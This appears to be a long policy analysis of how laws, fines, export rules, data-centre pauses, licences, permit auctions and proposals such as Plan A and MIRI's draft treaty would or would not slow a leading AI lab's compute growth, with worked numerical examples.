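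California's law gives some legal force to labs' voluntary promises. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a lab wrote a promise to pause into its framework and broke it, the state's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. But the lab could delete the promise first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

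Legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet objections, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The bill's only provision about owning chips would add to the supply by setting up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, if the state funds the work.

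New York's law looks more like a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not how many chips it has, and the Act does not let the regulator refuse a company for having too many. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

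The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a similar filing requirement and also requires the audit that California dropped. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the result. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The amended text of New York's law sets no minimum compute cost for the models it covers, although the same source says the law applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in compute.

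A federal law could replace some of these state rules. The proposed FRONTIER Act also uses the 10^26 threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced in July, it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This would give the government more information about one part of the reinvestment loop, but it would not limit what a lab spends. Congress has not passed any version, and none of the attempts so far to override state AI laws, listed in Broadband Breakfast's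 *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), is a statute.

### How long a cluster takes to reach 10^26

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of an H100 in the arithmetic commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs

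100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

It needs 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26. The times for other clusters under the same assumptions are:

| Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to 10^26 FLOP (US states) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

The laws therefore don't measure how much compute a company owns. A company with 10,000 chips can cross the American threshold by training one model for ten months, while a company with a million chips can stay below it by running existing models for customers, because answering requests is not training. The larger company could also train a new model of 9 × 10^25 FLOP every three days without crossing the threshold, though no leading lab would want to, since larger models have generally been better and easier to sell.

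The leader will train models above the threshold, and the laws have no higher tier. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figures, twice the EU threshold. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030. That would be 2,000 times the American threshold and need tens of millions of H100-class chips, yet it would trigger the same duties as a run of 2 × 10^26. The risk assessment might be longer and more expensive, but its cost would be tiny compared with that of the hardware.

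A threshold probably discourages only smaller developers near the threshold from using more compute, if it discourages anyone. In Europe, a small lab planning a model of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might cut it to 0.9 × 10^25 to avoid the extra work. In the American states, most small developers avoid this problem because of the $500 million revenue test. That suits laws meant to check the most powerful models without burdening newcomers, an aim SB 53 states explicitly. But these laws don't limit the leading developer's growth, because it crosses the threshold and keeps expanding.

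### Fines and market access

The largest state fines would hardly affect a leading lab's hardware budget. At $30,000 a chip, a $1 million fine costs as much as 33 chips and a $3 million fine as much as 100.

The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models much more, up to 3% of its annual revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion would be about $2 billion, or about 11% of a year's compute spending at its rate in the first half of 2026. For OpenAI, 3% of the $36 billion it forecast for 2026 would be $1.1 billion, or 0.6% of its average planned annual compute spending to 2030. Maximum fines on all of OpenAI's forecast revenue from 2026 to 2030 would total $25 billion, less than 3% of its compute budget for that period.

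A lab can also comply and avoid the fine without buying fewer chips, because the fine is for a missing risk assessment or a false answer to the Commission. It would affect the lab's compute growth only if the lab kept breaking the rules.

The Commission's power over market access could cost a lab more than a fine. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If Anthropic earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe (an assumed share) and had to withdraw all its models there, it would lose $13.4 billion a year in sales, and the losses would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months.

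A European ban would affect Anthropic's compute less than its revenue. Anthropic could use the chips that had served European customers for training or for customers elsewhere. When compute is scarce, sales elsewhere might replace much of the lost revenue. Anthropic could probably also keep selling an older model in Europe if the Commission objected only to the newest one. But a long ban on a lab's best models would make investors more cautious, and a lab that could not find other customers would have less reason to order chips.

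The Commission's power is also weak because the penalty for ignoring a request under Article 93 is again a fine of up to 3% of turnover, which on the figures above is much less than a year of European sales. The Commission could presumably impose further fines, and many business customers would not want to use a model that regulators had told its maker to withdraw. Open defiance therefore seems unlikely, but enforcing what looks like a sales ban still depends partly on a fine that a leading lab could afford.

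### The rule that limited where chips could go

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that did count a company's chips. It was meant to keep advanced AI hardware in the United States and allied countries, and to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining it through third countries.

Large American cloud companies could apply for an approved status that let them build data centres abroad without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they had to keep their AI compute within these limits:

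| Location | Limit | For a company with 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All countries outside the US and 18 allies | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of those countries | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

These limits were shares of a company's total chips, so a company could raise the number it was allowed to send by growing. Suppose the company in the table already had 250,000 chips outside the United States and its allies and wanted to send 50,000 more. It would have needed 1.2 million chips in total, so it would also have had to add 150,000 in the United States or allied countries. The rule would have given it a reason to buy three extra chips for every one it wanted to send.

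The rule also set absolute limits, but mostly on countries. For most countries outside the allied group, it capped total imports by companies without special status at about 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. This could have stopped a company from building a huge cluster in one of those countries, but not from building the same cluster in the United States.

Companies never had to comply with most of the rule's requirements. On 13 May 2025, two days before those requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries outside the favoured group.

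The remaining controls concern who gets the chips and where. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had been shipped. In November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. The rule is a useful precedent because it treats rented compute much like purchased compute, but it does not limit American labs. If anything, restricting sales to Chinese companies leaves more chips for American ones.

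### Pauses on new data centres

States have been more willing than the federal government to stop construction. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium on large data centres early in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits in June (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). On 14 July, New York became the first state with a pause when Governor Hochul imposed one by executive order.

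New York's order stops new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the electricity grid, water, air and climate goals (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). It lasts up to a year (Associated Press, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 50 megawatts would run about 33,000 chips. Projects seeking grid connections in New York at the time would have used more than 12 gigawatts, enough for about 8 million chips. However, the 12 gigawatts include large users other than data centres, and many projects that apply for a connection never get built.

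Texas paused approvals in August but exempted sites that supply their own power. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven bills on data centres. National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* describes rules on reporting, environmental reviews and who pays for electricity, but no moratorium or cap on computing capacity.

New Mexico may be the next state to pause new large data centre projects. Its governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to do this by executive order on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Legislators are discussing a moratorium of up to 18 months, and a few Democrats want a permanent ban. Opinion has moved quickly since July, when four legislators proposed a moratorium and their colleagues called the idea "dead on arrival".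 More states could well follow. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November's elections.

These pauses were meant to protect residents from higher bills, water shortages and pollution. A state can achieve that even if the company builds its data centre elsewhere. But a pause limits the leading AI company's total compute only if the company doesn't build the project anywhere.

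### Less compute, or compute somewhere else?

A lab with sites in several states can often move a blocked project. OpenAI has been working on sites in Georgia, Ohio and New Mexico, so a pause in New York would leave it with other options. Moving takes time, because a new site needs land, power and permits. If a lab planned to add 4 gigawatts in a year, including 1 gigawatt in a state that imposed a pause, it might lose up to a quarter of that year's expansion. It would lose less if it could enlarge another site, and it could make up the difference later.

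A company could also get more compute from data centres that already have approval. If a newer chip does twice as many operations per unit of electricity, replacing every chip in a 50-megawatt data centre doubles its compute without using more power. A pause on new construction would not prevent this unless officials treated the replacement as a new project. The company could also build abroad, although some countries require export licences for advanced chips.

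Construction pauses have an advantage over many other limits because they stop a building no matter who will own the chips or how the company raised the money, so a lab can't avoid them by renting. If enough states and countries paused construction together, total compute would grow more slowly.

But the leader might still get all the capacity it wanted. Suppose AI companies want to build 15 gigawatts of data centres, including 5 for the leader, but pauses in several states leave only 10 gigawatts of approved sites. If the leader outbids everyone else, it still gets its 5 gigawatts, and the other companies get 5 instead of 10. Total construction falls by a third, while the leader's share rises from a third to a half. A policy that slows AI as a whole could therefore make it easier for one company to dominate.

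A pause on new projects can also help companies that already have approval. Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in New Mexico, will serve Oracle and OpenAI. If the state let Jupiter proceed but stopped later projects, OpenAI would have compute in New Mexico that its rivals could not match there. Nathan Small, a state representative who backed Jupiter early on, now supports a moratorium. He says he is responding to constituents' worries about electricity and water. Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed the moratorium in July, fears that such late supporters will weaken the rules that follow it. The pause could cover later phases of Jupiter, depending on how the state defines a new project.

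The Texas exemption more clearly favours companies with money. Suppose a 1-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion with its chips, and a private gas plant adds $2.5 billion, or about 6%. If the data centre earns $10 billion a year after running costs, opening one year sooner pays for the plant four times over. A leading lab or its cloud supplier would have a strong reason to build the plant. A smaller company might be unable to borrow the extra money and would have to wait for the pause to end. The exemption is a sensible way to protect the grid, but it leaves the richest buyers free to expand. A shortage of turbines could slow them too, though they could pay the most for those available.

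California's new rules have a milder version of the same bias. Data centres lose some exemptions from environmental review, which could delay many projects. Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws* explains that a project can qualify for faster handling of environmental lawsuits if it pays the full cost of its grid connection and meets strict conditions on clean power and water. For example, the site must have enough zero-carbon storage to run at peak demand for four hours. A 1-gigawatt site would need 4 gigawatt-hours of storage, which would cost $800 million at an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour. That is only 2% of the price of the $40 billion data centre, but a company already struggling to finance the building might not be able to afford it.

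## What would licences, ownership limits or tradable permits do?

Licences and training ceilings would restrict the models a leading company could build, but it could still buy chips to run the models it already had. Limits on hardware would more directly restrict its ability to turn profits into more compute. A cap on total new compute, enforced through tradable permits, would slow the whole industry, but the leader could buy most of the permits unless the law also limited each company's holdings. No government appears to have adopted any of these limits for AI companies.

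| Design | Who decides | Quantity measured | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | A regulator, case by case | The planned size of a training run, usually with safety evidence | The company waits for permission and may not get it |
| Ceiling on training compute | A legislature or treaty, in advance | Operations used to train one model | The run is illegal |
| Limit on holdings | A legislature or regulator | Chips that one company owns or controls | The company stops adding chips or sells some |
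| Cap on total new compute, with permits | A government sets the total, and buyers compete for shares of it | New chips across all companies | The company has to buy a permit from the government or another company |

Suppose a company has 1 million chips, wants another million, and plans to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A licensing authority could approve the training run, refuse it or attach conditions. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on training compute would rule out the run, however good the safety evidence. Under either rule, the company could still buy the chips and use them to serve customers, unless the licence also covered large clusters. A holding limit of 1.5 million chips would let it buy half of what it wanted and train whatever it liked. Under a permit scheme, it could buy the full million if it outbid everyone else for the permits.

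### A Senate bill and a draft treaty

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an independent body to license advanced AI. In September 2025 they introduced a milder bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold three states already use. A developer could not release such a model without taking part and giving officials the information they requested. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

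The bill would work more like a licence to release a model than a licence to train one, since a company could keep training and buying chips during the tests. It sets no minimum test score. A full year of fines at the minimum rate would total $365 million, about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might be stricter. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill.

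The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, goes much further. It expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders. The treaty's first article would ban superintelligence and activities that "materially advance" towards it.

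A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times lower than the American states' threshold. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 20 times as much compute as this ceiling would allow, and a cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips would reach it in about seven hours. A lab could still sell access to its existing models, but it couldn't build much better ones. Its sales would probably level off, giving it less reason to order more chips. The ceiling could therefore slow hardware purchases without limiting them directly.

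No government appears to have endorsed the draft treaty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, cites past arms control as evidence that governments have done partly similar things. It acknowledges flaws in those earlier agreements and doesn't claim that this treaty would be easy.

Some proposals would enforce compute limits through the hardware. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit, and chips that need a renewed licence to keep working. They also propose a chip registry and limits on how many chips factories can make. They admit that some of these measures, especially the changes to chips, are not ready. A production limit would affect the reinvestment loop most, because it would restrict everyone's purchases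 regardless of how they used the chips.

### How better algorithms weaken a ceiling

A fixed ceiling becomes less strict as training methods improve. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could, after three years, match a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, which is more than GPT-4 used. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the ceiling whenever a model matches an older one with less compute.

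Researchers also need compute to find better methods, so a cap might slow that progress too. Barnett, who works at MIRI, tested this in July 2025 on 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. All of them went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had published unusually full details. For each one he went back to the original paper and estimated two quantities:

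- the total operations that the experiments used
- the speed of the hardware that the researchers had available

Research can use few operations in total and still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop but needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A cap on total operations would have allowed that research, but a tight cap on hardware would have prevented it. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations.

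Barnett then counted how many of the published experiments would have fitted under caps of different sizes. If researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. A hardware cap of eight H100s gave about the same result. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

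The result is uncertain because published papers leave out failed experiments, which could have used a lot of compute, and some ideas need much larger tests before a lab will trust them. The sample also omits secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and everything after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the operations required have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and by 2028 the typical one may need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps near those levels might slow research.

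A leader with a holding limit of a million chips would be far from these levels. It could keep improving its algorithms to get more out of each chip. Barnett suggests combining caps with other legal restrictions, and MIRI's draft does this by banning some research as well as large training runs.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for limiting total compute, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The nonprofit is best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence ends in disaster. Plan A is also written as a story, but its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, make AI research public, and limit the growth of compute and robots.

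Summaries disagree about how strict the growth limit is. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, say that countries cap growth at one doubling a year. In the scenario's text, production of compute and robots can grow fourfold a year, or two doublings. The lower limit may refer to the economy, which grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33 in their summary.

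The difference decides whether the cap would restrict anyone at today's growth rate. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Here is what each rate would do to the total:

| Yearly growth | Compute after five years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| One doubling (the summary) | 32 |
| 3.3-fold (Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth) | About 390 |
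| Fourfold (the scenario) | 1,024 |

A cap of one doubling would restrict growth immediately, but a fourfold cap would not unless growth sped up. In the story it does, because AI and robots help to build more chips and factories. By 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and as much compute as 5 billion H100s. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that many H100s would use about twice as much electricity as the whole world does now, though newer chips would need far less. The robot limit leaves even more room, because it would allow a doubling every six months, while production now doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*.

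Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a scenario in which governments auction the permits that companies need to add compute or robots. Demand pushes the price of a one-robot permit to about $200,000 by 2032. The American government distributes most of the fees from both kinds of permit to the country's adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives the payment as $45,000 per person in 2032, rising to $1 million by 2035.

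The 2032 numbers are roughly consistent. If all 80 million robots had permits at $200,000 each, the government would collect $16 trillion, and a $45,000 dividend for about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion. But these numbers are illustrations from a speculative model, and other accounts differ. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

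The dividend also depends on the cap being lower than the expansion companies want. If companies want to expand 3.3-fold and the law allows fourfold, there are enough permits for everyone and the price falls to almost nothing. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* says the plan's economic model, which produces 50% growth in 2032, leaves out most of the frictions that slow real economies. It also reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that permit revenue could pay for such a large increase in welfare spending. That doubt seems well founded, since a government that based its promises on the 2032 figures would be relying on an unprecedented economic boom.

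If the cap did bind, permit fees would reduce the profits available to buy more compute. Suppose each new chip earns the leader $35,000 after purchase and running costs. If rivals could earn nearly as much per chip, bidding might push the permit price close to $35,000 and leave the leader little profit to reinvest. Some of the fees would return to AI companies when people spent their dividends on AI services.

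Kokotajlo also favours a smaller step that one country could take alone, requiring labs to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. This would immediately constrain OpenAI, which forecast in early 2026 that training would account for about two-thirds of its spending on training and running models. But the rule would push compute towards the work that earns money. A lab at the limit that wanted another 100,000 chips for research would also have to use 400,000 more to serve customers. That might slow the improvement of AI while speeding up the growth of the lab's hardware.

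### Why the leader could buy most of the permits

Suppose a government caps new compute at 1 million chips and auctions 100 permits, each good for 10,000 chips. The leader earns the most from each chip, so it can bid the most:

| Bidder | Permits wanted | Most it will pay per permit |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 70 | $300 million |
| Rival A | 50 | $200 million |
| Rival B | 50 | $100 million |

The permits go to the highest bidders, and all winners pay the same price, set by the highest losing bid. The outcome depends on whether the government also limits how many permits one company can hold:

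| Result | No cap | Cap only | Cap, with at most 40 permits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 700,000 chips | 700,000 | 400,000 |
| Rival A | 500,000 chips | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Rival B | 500,000 chips | 0 | 200,000 |
| Total | 1.7 million chips | 1 million | 1 million |
| Leader's share | 41% | 70% | 40% |
| Price per permit | – | $200 million | $100 million |
| Government revenue | – | $20 billion | $10 billion |

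The cap alone cuts new compute by 41%, and all of the cut falls on the rivals. The leader gets every chip it wanted and pays $14 billion for the permits. That expense might slow its later purchases, but Anthropic raised more than seven times that amount when it went public.

The holding limit spreads the chips more evenly without changing the total. It also halves the government's revenue. Without the limit, Rival A's losing bids set the price at $200 million. With it, Rival A gets all the permits it may hold, so Rival B's losing bids set the price at $100 million. A government that used permit fees to pay a dividend would therefore have a reason to keep the limit loose.

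The limit would also have to cover resold permits, or the leader could exceed it by buying from rivals after the auction. Like any holding limit, it would need to count rented chips and those held by affiliates. A leader might buy permits it didn't need in order to keep rivals from expanding. A rule that cancelled unused permits after a year would make that more expensive.

Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo as expecting Plan A to prevent an oligopoly in another way, because slower progress and public research would let other companies and countries catch up. That would reduce a leader's advantage in algorithms, which might let its rivals bid more for permits. But a company with more customers or cheaper capital could still outbid them, and a published algorithm is of limited use without a permit for the chips to run it.

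### The limit on mobile spectrum

From 1994 until the start of 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies, limited how much spectrum a mobile operator could hold. When it set the limit, it was about to auction a large amount of new spectrum and wanted to prevent a few companies from buying it all. No operator could hold more than 45 megahertz of the main mobile frequencies in any one area. About 180 megahertz was available, so there was room for at least four operators even if each held the maximum. If an operator owned 20% or more of another licence holder, that company's spectrum generally counted towards the operator's limit too.

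Competition grew quickly. By 2001 about three-quarters of Americans lived in counties with five or more mobile operators, and prices had fallen sharply. The cap probably helped new companies enter, but the FCC had also more than tripled the spectrum available for mobile phones, which would have attracted competitors anyway. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the cap.

Operators complained that the limit left them short of capacity in big cities and for new data services. The FCC raised it to 55 megahertz in rural areas in 1999 and everywhere else in 2001. It ended the cap on 1 January 2003, reasoning that the market had become competitive enough for it to judge deals one at a time. Large mergers followed, including Cingular's purchase of AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint's merger with Nextel in 2005.

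Enforcing the spectrum cap was fairly easy because the FCC issued the licences and knew who held them. The amount of usable spectrum also changed slowly, whereas total compute more than triples in a year. If a law limited each company to 25% of all compute and the total grew fourfold a year, a company at its limit could also grow fourfold. That would preserve competition, which was the FCC's purpose, but wouldn't slow the leader in absolute terms. A fixed limit of, say, 2 million chips would restrain the leader more each year, but the pressure to raise it would also grow, as it did for spectrum.

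### Permits to make AI more efficient

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a permit scheme for a different purpose. They want to reduce AI companies' energy use and give academics and smaller companies a better chance of competing. Their scheme covers only inference, because they think a cap on all AI computing would be too harsh on research. Governments would give the permits away so that companies would have less reason to move abroad.

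Each company's free allowance equals its output times an efficiency benchmark, times an adjustment factor. Suppose the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of computing and the adjustment factor is 1. Two companies that each do 100 units of computing would both receive an allowance of 100 units of power. If one uses only 80, it can sell its spare allowance of 20 to the other, which uses 120. A small company with efficient software could earn money this way.

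The paper also proves, under its assumptions, that companies would compute less. A company in the model chooses an amount of computing *x*. More computing improves its AI, with diminishing returns that depend on a number *k*, and each unit costs *a*. Without permits, the best choice is

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

If each unit requires a permit that costs *b*, *a* + *b* replaces *a* in the formula. With *k*, *a* and *b* all equal to 1, computing falls from 1 unit to about 0.71. The free allowance isn't in the formula because it affects how much money the company has but not how much it computes. A company that uses a free permit can't sell it, so using it costs as much as buying one.

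That proof assumes a fixed allowance, but in the proposed scheme the allowance rises with output. If both companies in the example double their computing, their allowances double too. If the regulator tightened the benchmark by 10% that year, their total allowance would still rise by 80%. A company would also have less reason to limit its computing if it expected extra computing to increase its later allowance. So the scheme might make each unit of computing cleaner while placing no firm limit on the total. It could still put some pressure on a leading company, since Bornstein and Bedi would let the regulator reduce the adjustment factor for monopolistic conduct. A factor of 0.8 would cut the company's free allowance by a fifth.

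The exemption for training also lets a lab shift chips from serving customers to research, as it could under a token tax.

### How inspectors would check

The evidence inspectors need depends on the limit. To enforce a cap on new compute, they could count advanced chips as they leave the factories, which only a few companies operate. A holding limit also requires a register of who owns and rents each chip. To enforce a training ceiling or licence, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing, and companies will not want to reveal their methods or their customers' data.

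*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would put monitoring hardware in data centres and use a jointly verified facility to analyse data without exposing private information. AI on devices outside data centres would be harder to check, particularly in weapons. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that a consortium of government and industry coordinate efforts to build a fully verifiable data centre.

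Verification looks affordable, at least on the estimates of Plan A's supporters. Rodriguez and Cox report that it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $40 million to $400 million for a $40 billion centre.

Hidden chips undermine some limits much more than others. According to Alexander, Plan A assumes governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had 20 million H100-class chips, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000. An error that small hardly affects a cap on total compute. But if one group gathered all 300,000 in a secret data centre, it could break MIRI's ceiling in a little over two hours.

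### Surveillance, rivalry and entrenchment

Critics of Plan A compare control over compute to authoritarian rule. Mowshowitz lists this among ten common objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and answers that serious problems often require burdens and restrictions, which do not by themselves make a government authoritarian. That is true, but it leaves open how much monitoring would be too much. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly supports governing AI through its hardware, warns that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and centralise power.

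A more specific reply is that the rules would apply to large data centres and not to people's laptops. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that the exemption for laptops might not last. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A suggests capping it too, or redesigning consumer chips so that nobody could train AI on them. Kokotajlo would keep customers' conversations private but make AI research completely open. A holding limit is much less intrusive than that, because inspectors have to count chips but not examine anyone's work.

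National rivalry is a harder problem, since an American cap would not apply to Chinese companies. Alexander thinks China might accept a joint limit because it is behind and would gain from enforced parity. By the same reasoning, an American government might refuse to give up its lead. The two countries would also have to divide the total between them, and quotas based on existing stocks would favour the United States in chips but China in robots. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China.

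The politics of late 2026 do not favour licensing or permit schemes. On 2 September all G20 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed guidelines that advise against creating new regulators for AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, but a licensing authority or permit agency would be the kind of regulator they advise against. Plan A's creators put the chance of anything like their plan happening at 5% to 20%.

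An agreement could also collapse after several years. According to Windfall Trust, Tom Davidson of Forethought warns that holding back algorithms while compute keeps growing would make any later race much faster. Kokotajlo responds that governments should destroy the data centres built under the agreement if it breaks down. A lower cap on compute would reduce the danger without anyone having to destroy data centres, but it would also give up more of the growth that is supposed to make Plan A popular.

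Licences and permits could also protect companies already ahead, the worry behind Andrew Ferguson's "moat-digging" remark. A large lab can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up cannot. Free permits would protect leading companies even more if the government allocated them by past use, known as grandfathering. A company that used half of last year's compute would receive half of the permits free, while a new company would have to buy all its permits from competitors.

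Auctions avoid that problem but favour the richest bidders, so a government might reserve some permits for newcomers. The FCC tried this with mobile spectrum in the 1990s. NextWave, a new company, won many of the reserved licences with bids of about $4.7 billion, couldn't pay, and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. Much of its spectrum then went unused for years while NextWave and the FCC fought over it in court.

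## How much would each limit slow a company that doubles its compute every year?

Suppose a company doubles its compute every year and pays for all of it from its own earnings. A 20% revenue share would lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to about 18, and a 50% levy on its cash would lengthen it to about 25. A 1% levy, the lowest rate in the windfall clause, would add about three days. But this hypothetical company earns far more per dollar of hardware than OpenAI appears to. Real labs rely heavily on investors' money, so a levy on earnings would slow them much less unless it also made investors less willing to invest.

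### A formula for yearly growth

The following formula is an illustration, not a forecast:

yearly growth factor = 1 − *d* + *s* × *m* + *f*

A growth factor of 2 means that compute doubles in a year. Compute is counted in dollars, at what the hardware cost, and the letters mean:

- *d*: the share of compute that wears out or becomes obsolete each year
- *m*: the cash that each dollar of compute earns in a year, after running costs
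- *s*: the share of that cash that the company spends on more compute
- *f*: the outside finance that it spends on compute, per dollar of compute it already has

Each dollar of compute brings in $2 of revenue a year. Running costs are 40% of that, or 80 cents, so *m* is 1.2. A fifth of the hardware wears out every year. The company reinvests all the revenue left after running costs and raises no outside funding, so its compute grows by a factor of 1 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 2 each year.

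| Limit | Taken per dollar of compute | Growth factor | Doubling time | Compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2.00 | 12 months | 32 times |
| 1% levy on cash | $0.012 | 1.99 | 12.1 months | 31 times |
| 3% tax on revenue | $0.06 | 1.94 | 12.6 months | 27 times |
| 20% revenue share | $0.40 | 1.60 | 18 months | 10 times |
| 50% levy on cash | $0.60 | 1.40 | 25 months | 5 times |
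| 50% levy on cash, with chips fully deductible | $0 | 2.00 | 12 months | 32 times |

The 20% revenue share takes a third of the company's cash, because the company still has to pay its running costs out of the other 80%. The profits tax with expensing (last row) collects nothing, because the company spends all $1.20 on chips and can deduct all of it. If the company couldn't deduct chips at all, a tax at the US rate of 21% would lengthen the doubling time to about 15 months.

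OpenAI's old profit cap would not change any of the numbers in the table. It could only have lowered *f*.

### Investors' money

If outside investors supply 40 cents for every dollar of compute, the company under the 20% revenue share again doubles its compute every year, but its owners give up part of the company in exchange.

The assumption of $2 in yearly revenue per dollar of hardware is generous. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue per dollar of infrastructure cost in the second quarter of 2026, but that cost was for using hardware. The formula uses the price of buying the hardware, which is several times a year's rent.

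Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports revenue of about $20 billion in 2025, when the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute. That much capacity would cost about $72 billion, so each dollar of compute brought in about 28 cents of revenue that year. Using the average of the company's capacity at the start and end of the year raises the figure to 42 cents.

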